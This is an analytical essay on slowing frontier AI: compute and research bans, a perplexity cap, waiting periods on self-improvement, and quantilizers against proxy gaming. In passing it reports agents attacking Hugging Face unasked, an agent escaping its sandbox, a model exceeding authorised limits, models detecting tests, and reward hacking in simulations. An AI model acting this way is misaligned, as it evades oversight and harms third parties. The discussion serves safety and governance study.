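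The hardwired pause largely solves one problem with simpler plans. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that stop training but keep adding computing power. Each year, either country could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, has this weakness because it includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If factories stop making chips that can train models, most of the growth in computing power stops too.

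It would also reduce the "overhang", the unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in capability when a pause ended. Researchers disagree about how dangerous an overhang would be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which a 12-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress lowers the total risk, because the developer later uses the extra computing power to get through the more dangerous stages faster. In the same model, a pause that begins after about 13 months raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on assuming that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If the danger rises faster than that, catching up quickly could make a pause harmful.

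### How better methods erode the limits

A limit on computation does not limit capability, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. The time until a small training run can match an earlier, larger one is

years = ln(larger run ÷ smaller run) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

If a frontier run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it uses 500 times the MIRI limit. 100,000 H100s would perform roughly that many operations in five months at 40% of full speed. Astra's total may have been higher because newer chips are faster.

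| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a run at the ban (10²⁴) matches it | Years until a run free of controls (10²²) matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The middle row uses an estimate that Scher and colleagues take from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). Ho's team studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run at the ban's threshold would catch up in about six years, with a range of 3.7 to 10.5 years across the interval. The other two rows are illustrations that use rates slightly outside the interval.

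The interval understates the uncertainty, because a halt would change the conditions that produced the trend. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that some improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones, so runs under a cap might gain less than the historical average. But developers could train small models on the answers of existing large models, which might make the small models improve faster.

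Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, on its own cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators could prepare for a steady threefold gain each year, but they might get no warning of another jump as large as the transformer, or of a method that hardly needs AI chips.

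The hardware limit has the same weakness. With a threefold yearly gain, the largest permitted private cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two years and less than one after three years to give the same protection. Eventually governments would need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

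By the same calculation, a ten-year hardwired pause looks doubtful. If efficiency tripled every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two after a decade, and people could easily hide two old chips. If efficiency grew 1.5 times a year, the run would need about 1,700, which would be much harder to hide. A ten-year pause is therefore realistic only if efficiency improves far more slowly than it has in the past. Progress might slow that much, since researchers would have fewer chips for testing new methods, but a lasting pause would probably have to restrict research as well.

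These figures show when a small run could match an existing model. Going well beyond that model would take longer, about two years for each further tenfold increase in equivalent training compute at a threefold yearly gain. This gives governments some extra time, but nobody knows how far beyond current models the serious danger begins.

### Restricting research

The MIRI treaty would ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or helps people evade the inspectors. Work on specialised AI could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop the efficiency gains.

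Compliance would be hard to check because much of the research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Peter Barnett that developers needed fewer than 8 H100s to come up with about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The treaty would allow private clusters twice that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team trying to advance the frontier would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. Governments could also monitor the people with the necessary skills, because there are few of them. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate.

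He lists 28 ways to enforce or check a research ban and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects, followed by intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Large rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

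Scher ranks automated code review highest for companies that have declared themselves. An AI system would read all of a company's code and report anything that looked like forbidden research, without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. But the inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code, that nobody could fool it and that it wasn't sabotaging the review.

The second option on that list, full-time auditors inside the companies, looks safer for now. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, so governments know how to run such a system. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a version in which American and Chinese inspectors could walk around the offices and read company messages, work logs and code. They could probably detect quite subtle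 violations. They would also learn valuable methods, and if they passed these on at home, the inspections could speed up the progress the treaty was meant to stop.

Whistleblowers are less dependable than their place at the top of the list suggests. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, and a secret AI project would need far fewer people. Whistleblowers are probably most useful in open societies, where people can contact a journalist or leave the country, so under a treaty that relied on them, cheating would be easier to detect in America than in China.

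A ban could still slow research greatly without catching everyone. Most companies and investors would leave the field if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, progress that would have taken 5.7 years would take 57 even at the 10% level. The gains would probably slow less than that, because some of today's work is duplicated and a government could put its best people on a secret project.

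Automated research would undermine much of this. A government that used AI models for secret research would need fewer people who might inform on it, and small models can run on ordinary computers. Automation might also speed up research. If it doubled the pace of progress, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold, and the 5.7 years would shrink to 2.8.

Automating AI research would help inspectors in one way, because they could record everything an automated researcher does without violating anyone's privacy, but only on computers they knew about. Scher therefore includes measures to stop companies from developing or spreading models that can do AI research. Those measures probably matter more than any of the methods for watching people, and they are the most urgent, since nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

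### Hidden projects and scattered training

Supporters of a pause also worry about cheating. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI collectively, but warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Anthropic added that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

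Fithian answers that a cheat would need a huge number of chips. He says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret frontier run would take up much of the country's supply for months, and the government would have to pretend those chips were doing something else. This argument is convincing for the first few years of an agreement, but becomes less so as the number of chips required falls. It also doesn't apply to small experiments, and the three professors concede in Mint that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

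Another way to cheat would be to spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each, running at half their peak speed, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if the connections between sites were fast enough. The MIRI treaty counts computers that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and would ban research into distributed training. These rules would make the practice illegal without making it much easier to detect.

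The same hundred sites would need 20 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching it in two weeks would take 50,000 sites and 800,000 chips. Distributed training therefore threatens a strict cap like MIRI's much sooner than it threatens a limit set near today's frontier. *The Closing Window* says control would be difficult to restore once distributed training works well, and almost impossible if new methods make large training runs unnecessary.

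### Surveillance and concentrated power

A government that tracks chips, interviews researchers and reads their messages could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes under international supervision.

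The comparison works only if somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts. If nobody could, the better argument is that some loss of privacy is preferable to extinction. Some measures would intrude much more than others. A register of large data centres would hardly affect ordinary people, whereas monitoring software on researchers' computers would directly affect thousands of people. If better methods made small computers dangerous, the choice would be between monitoring almost everyone and giving up the limit. Restricting research early, while it involves a fairly small group, might therefore prevent much wider surveillance later.

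Companies could also gain too much power. If nobody may train a new frontier model, the companies that own the existing ones face no new competitors. Fithian and his co-authors warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to prevent competition.

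### What a halt would cost

A halt would leave today's models in use, and inference-only chips might make them cheaper to run. Joel Brookhart of the research company SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in training would not cause a "material slowdown" in AI companies' growth, because they could keep serving customers with their current models. He was commenting on proposals for a fairly short pause, and his reasoning is much less reassuring over ten years. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, make sense only if demand keeps growing. When industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day and Intel's fell 6%.

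The larger loss would be discoveries that future models might have made possible, including medicines. Exemptions for medical AI would save some of these, but nobody knows how many, because nobody can tell which cures would need a more capable general system rather than a specialised one. The MIRI researchers accept the loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably prefer a much shorter halt, or none.

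### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. One obstacle is President Trump's fear of losing ground to China. Even Amodei, who favours a slower pace, thinks a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder to negotiate than a ban on a few dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. The hardwired pause also depends on this missing will, since it covers only a case in which both countries already want to stop and each needs proof that the other has done so.

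The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would hold. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article argues that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to limit the number. This matters for AI because one successful cheat could be enough for a disaster. The argument suggests that the United States and China would have to put real pressure on other countries to join, which the MIRI plan relies on them doing, but it doesn't show that a treaty would be useless.

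Public opinion could change quickly. Holliday thinks a cyberattack that crippled important infrastructure might transform what politicians regard as reasonable. The MIRI proposal therefore begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, so that part of the system would be ready if leaders decided to adopt the rest.

The United States could also slow down without waiting for an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that if it halted completely, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Chinese companies would therefore slow down too if American companies released less for them to learn from. This makes a modest slowdown less risky for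 the United States than many people assume, but the lead would still run out long before the end of a ten-year pause.

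## Capping capability and slowing self-improvement

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans to keep developing AI under limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a cap on how intelligent AI may become. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed laws that would, among other things, slow the use of AI to build better AI.

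### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even an AI system with exactly the right goals if they could no longer understand it. OpenAI therefore wants evolving limits, with proof of safeguards at each threshold. If every company followed the same rule, careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones.

The technical part of the plan comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published eight days earlier. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects the usual ways of checking a model's goals to become less reliable, partly because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. One of the main checks today is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki suggests that developers stay below the first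 limit until they have a successor to this method. He thinks AI could discover many better training methods in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that monitoring probably won't keep up, even with AI's help.

Much of the plan is still missing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

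### How perplexity works

OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is easy to calculate. A language model reads a text that it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39. The perplexity is therefore e^1.39, or 4, equivalent to an even choice among four options. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

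Researchers usually report the logarithm, which is 1.39 in this example. This is the "average prediction error" that Hoffmann and colleagues related to model size and data. OpenAI has now published its scores, which companies normally keep secret. The test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

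| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins, although it would stop developers from going higher before they were ready.

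### Whether perplexity would work as a cap

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity doesn't loosen as people or AI systems find more efficient training methods. Developers can measure perplexity throughout a training run and predict it fairly well beforehand, so they could stop before crossing the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of limit.

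However, the score covers only the first stage of training. Pachocki accepts this, and Mint's *Explained* quotes his example that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. The score also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and from software that tries many answers.

OpenAI's models show how large this gap can be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon for software tasks grew more than 40-fold. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement.

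This reading depends on the graph being accurate. Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that. Mowshowitz doubts that the flat stretch is an error. Since GPT-5.3 the scores have fallen quickly again, so a perplexity cap might restrict companies more today than it would have in 2024.

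*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose original, text-predicting versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the most advanced models, a cap would slow progress by at most about half.

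A cap would probably slow progress less than that at first, because companies would move staff and computers from the first stage of training to the later ones. But gains from the later stages might reach a ceiling if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, as Yang Yue and colleagues found. Nobody has tested how high the ceiling is. Ivanov says it is far from certain that his result applies to the leading companies' models.

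The choice of test text matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that no model could get its error below 1.69 on their training text, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 on OpenAI's code because code is more predictable than most writing. One average can hide large differences like this, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured models separately on 546 kinds of text. Regulators would have to decide which kinds matter for safety. They might worry more about a model that predicts biology papers well than about one that predicts sports reports well.

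The way a model divides text into tokens can also change the score. Suppose two models each have prediction errors totalling 100 on the same document. If one splits the document into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.25, although they predicted the document equally well. Microsoft's AI chief raised this kind of objection to comparing companies' scores, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would solve most of this problem, but companies would still need a common test text. A public text would soon end up in training data, and keeping the text private would require a trusted body with access to each company's unfinished models.

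Companies now want their models to have low perplexity, but a cap would also give them a reason to build capable models that score badly. They could leave text like the test sample out of the first stage of training and teach those skills later. Perplexity would then become a less reliable measure of capability, as any proxy does once people optimise for it. Inspectors could make the cap harder to evade by using several secret texts and changing them often.

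Equal drops in the score also don't mean equal gains in ability. Some unpredictability will always remain, and Pachocki doesn't know how much, so the lowest possible score is unknown. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. He expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence, so later limits should probably be closer together than earlier ones.

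In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) rejects the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. He compares it to hardness on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The comparison is a good reason not to treat perplexity as a model's IQ, as OpenAI comes close to doing. It is a weaker objection to capping capability, because a cap needs only a ranking, just as a rule against minerals harder than topaz would.

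The ranking still has to match how dangerous the models are, and it is a poor measure of how AI compares with people. Language models overtook humans at predicting the next token years ago, long before they could do most jobs. Perplexity would therefore be one useful warning sign, but an effective cap would also need tests of the finished system with its tools, memory and software for trying many answers. The strictness of OpenAI's cap would depend largely on which other evaluations it included.

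### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had begun to argue for a slower pace in September. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that "an extra year or two" spent on safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

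Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had started to speed up its own development, which METR later partly confirmed at Anthropic. Second, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, during a test of their hacking skills. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

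In September he asked companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also asked democratic governments and companies to agree on limits to the pace of AI, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. In November, according to Diario TI, he turned the first two requests into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at the frontier.

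- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors who work on site.
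- A company would have to wait before it used a much more capable model to develop future frontier models.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could pass them only if safety had improved to match.

The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's plan, and Amodei, like OpenAI, gives no values for the thresholds. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities to perplexity but has not named a measure of its own. The two proposals differ most on who would be in charge. OpenAI wants companies to agree on common standards and gives government no specific role, whereas Amodei wants legal rules because one careless company could endanger everyone.

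Mowshowitz supports most of these principles but doubts they would have much force. A company could write a risk assessment that technically complied with the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic has already shown how this can happen, with one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it actually follows. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because real access would expose trade secrets. An agency with the power to block a training run would answer part of this criticism, if it had enough expert staff to know when to use that power.

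### Waiting periods

The most specific part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. People could study the model during that time and use it for safety research straight away. The waiting period is a compromise. Amodei doesn't want to ban AI from AI research altogether, since companies have long used it for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data, but he considers it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement.

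Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. An example shows how much difference the length makes. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, all of the work depends on the latest model, and everything stops during the wait. A wait of W days then cuts the number of generations per year by

W ÷ (120 + W)

The fourth column in the table below covers the case where the company instead keeps using its previous model and makes 80% as much progress each day as it would with the new one.

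| Wait | Generations a year if work stops | Reduction if work stops | Reduction if the older model keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 10% | 2% |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 43% | 13% |

The real effect is probably closer to the fourth column, because older models remain available after a new one is released. People also keep working, and large training runs keep the computers busy for weeks anyway. A company could use much of the wait to run experiments, prepare data or train another model with the help it already has.

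The wait would matter more if AI greatly sped up research. If a company needed only 30 days to build a new generation, a 60-day wait in which all work stopped would cut the number of generations by two thirds. Even if building took no time, and each model helped to create the next, there could be no more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, or 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair because the rule would do little at today's speed but could prevent runaway self-improvement.

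It would not limit the size of each step. A company might make fewer, bigger improvements, or a series of small ones, none of which counted as a model with "significantly greater capabilities". The exemption for safety work could also allow work that increases capability. For example, a method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model easier to check but can also make it more capable. Embedded evaluators would need to see what employees asked the new model to do and decide which work was really about safety.

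Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and he thinks even that is generous. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h. He now compares the plan to slowing to 85 km/h and says the driver should stop.

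His arithmetic is right, but it is a better argument against Anthropic's experiment than against the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, but only if nobody made progress during the waits. If work continued at 80% of the speed with an older model, the delay would shrink to between 72 and 108 days, so an effective law would probably need much longer waits or restrictions on older models as well.

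Fourteen days is also short for a careful study. METR took eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Checking a single model for danger is a different task, but METR's experience suggests that outsiders could finish serious work in 60 to 90 days and hardly in two weeks. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei replies that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

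### What companies have done without a law

Companies had held back before November, usually briefly. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first downloadable language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, then released it in early August. In September 2026, after an agent escaped from the restricted computer environment where OpenAI was training it, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

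Anthropic's delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. The company has moved the start of training from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from improving capabilities to security and safety, and more than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders. Staff have also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. Moving those people probably matters more than the six-week delay, because they will go on doing safety work after it ends.

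These decisions show that companies can restrain themselves, even at some loss to themselves. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible.

But none of these steps stopped development for long. OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November and was working on a better one. Anthropic's smaller research projects will continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Pausing the release of models makes the public safer from misuse, but it may do little to slow a company that keeps using them in its own research.

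Promises of future restraint have been less reliable than actual pauses. Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Such exceptions make sense for a single company, but they weaken its restraint most when competition is close.

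Mowshowitz is not reassured by Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI looks impossible, because Amodei hasn't explained why he now thinks it is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong. A stated test for when to stop would be more convincing than a promise that depends on the judgement of one person with a large stake in the answer. Amodei describes Anthropic's new measures as experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

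Competitors have not all followed. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and on 29 November Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent progress to self-improvement. Voluntary restraint can therefore gain weeks, provide examples for lawmakers to copy and show that a pause need not ruin a company, but it can't prevent strong optimisation while another frontier company keeps going.

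Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop anyway. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. But if rivals are only a few months behind, stopping alone would directly delay the danger by a few months at most. Any larger benefit would have to come from shocking the public and governments. The shock might be powerful if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its main business out of fear, but stopping would be a gamble, and Anthropic would lose most of its influence over how others build AI.

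### Entrenched companies and China

Some critics suspect that the companies want rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that expensive regulation would let firms that can afford large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei, who writes at length about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

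The waiting period is a poor example of the first danger because it would apply to models that advance the frontier, so a newcomer still catching up could use its best model in research without waiting. A cap would also let smaller companies catch up while it held the leaders back. The testing and licensing rules are more worrying, because a challenger would face them just as it became good enough to compete. OpenAI's idea of standards agreed among companies could be worse, since the existing leaders would choose the limits and how to measure them. Amodei accepts that competition law may prevent companies from coordinating by themselves.

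Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, cited in Diario TI, says the company pushes for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes. A draft law from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state AI laws. But in his November essay, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further, and that companies should stay liable in court even when they follow the rules. Congress could hold Anthropic to the position in the essay, and the wording of any bill the company supports will be better evidence of its intentions than the draft or the essay.

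Le Pogam's complaint about officials applies to any law that lets an agency block a training run. Such a law could let judges review the agency's decisions and require the agency to publish its reasons, which would limit abuse without removing the power to block runs. Neither company's plan covers these safeguards in any detail.

Other critics fear that China would gain. In the example with 120 days between generations, American companies would lose about four months of progress each year if all work stopped during a 60-day wait. Chinese companies that kept up their present speed would close a six-month lead in 18 months and a twelve-month lead in three years. If American companies instead used older models to keep working at 80% of normal speed during the wait, they would lose only about one month a year, and either lead would last more than five years. A stricter wait would therefore depend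 more on an agreement with China.

Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's access to data centres abroad. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that China would struggle to advance the frontier much further alone. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down too. These arguments support a wait of two or three months, but they don't show that the United States could keep extending it for years if China refused to join.

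## Building systems that optimise less hard

Caps and waiting periods limit how capable AI becomes. Developers could also make a system, whatever its capability, search less hard for the plan with the highest score. The proxy used for scoring would be just as imperfect, but the system would be less likely to find the extreme plans for which the proxy is most wrong.

### Satisficing

The simplest approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. A share-trading system built to maximise would try to make as much money as possible, while one built to satisfice would accept any plan it expects to earn at least, say, $1 million.

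The most extreme plan also passes this test. Cautious investing and a scheme that crashes the stock market might both earn $1 million, and nothing in the rule favours caution, so the choice depends on which plan the system happens to consider first. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) discusses another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because a powerful helper is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A demanding target makes things worse. If the system must be 99.99% sure of earning the money, few ordinary plans will qualify, and it has a reason to gather far more resources than it needs.

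### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for choosing among good plans. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human professional, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and chooses among them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 100%, it imitates the professional. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the professional might conceivably take.

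Suppose the professional would choose among 1,000 plans at random, with equal probability, and the plan with the highest score would cause a disaster. The professional has a 0.1% chance of picking that plan. A quantilizer with q = 1% chooses at random among the ten highest-scoring plans, so its chance is 10%, while a maximiser always picks it.

The general guarantee follows from how the quantilizer changes the probabilities. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, which now has to grow to 1, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q. It never chooses the others. For every action, therefore,

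Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action would do, and adding up over all the actions, gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution ÷ q

If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Every action it takes ranks in the top 1%, which amounts to at least 6.6 bits of optimisation. The proof covers every kind of harm, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate what could go wrong. Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on every possible harm.

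The limit describes the worst case, in which all the harmful actions score near the top. If they score no better than other actions, quantilizing doesn't raise the risk. MIRI's example is an AI that could lower cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximiser might do this, but a quantilizer probably wouldn't, because doctors almost never would. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to hand its job to a maximiser.

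Each further bit of selection doubles the upper limit on the probability of harm. With a base risk of one in a million, the limit exceeds 100% by 20 bits and so no longer guarantees anything.

### How selective to be

Ryan Carey worked out when quantilizing is better than simply imitating people or maximising the proxy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into its proxy score and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and averages k in the base distribution, then

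true value ≥ average proxy score of the actions kept − k ÷ q

Suppose that proxy scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that k is 0.01.

| Share of actions kept | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
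| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best when the system keeps between 2% and 3% of the actions. This is an example of the Goldilocks result, proved by Marklund and colleagues, that an intermediate amount of optimisation beats both extremes. To find the right amount, though, the designer has to estimate k, the average size of something the proxy leaves out.

The guarantee no longer holds if hidden gains can be unlimited too. People's ordinary actions might then look harmless on average only because a few large hidden benefits cancel out large hidden harms. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so only imitation is then safe. The essay *When to use quantilization* treats unlimited hidden gains as the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have consequences far into the future. Quantilizing is therefore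 better suited to limited tasks.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a system that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the true objective in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at a driving task. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey's systems had to learn the base distribution from a limited number of demonstrations, 380 for pinball, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that learning.

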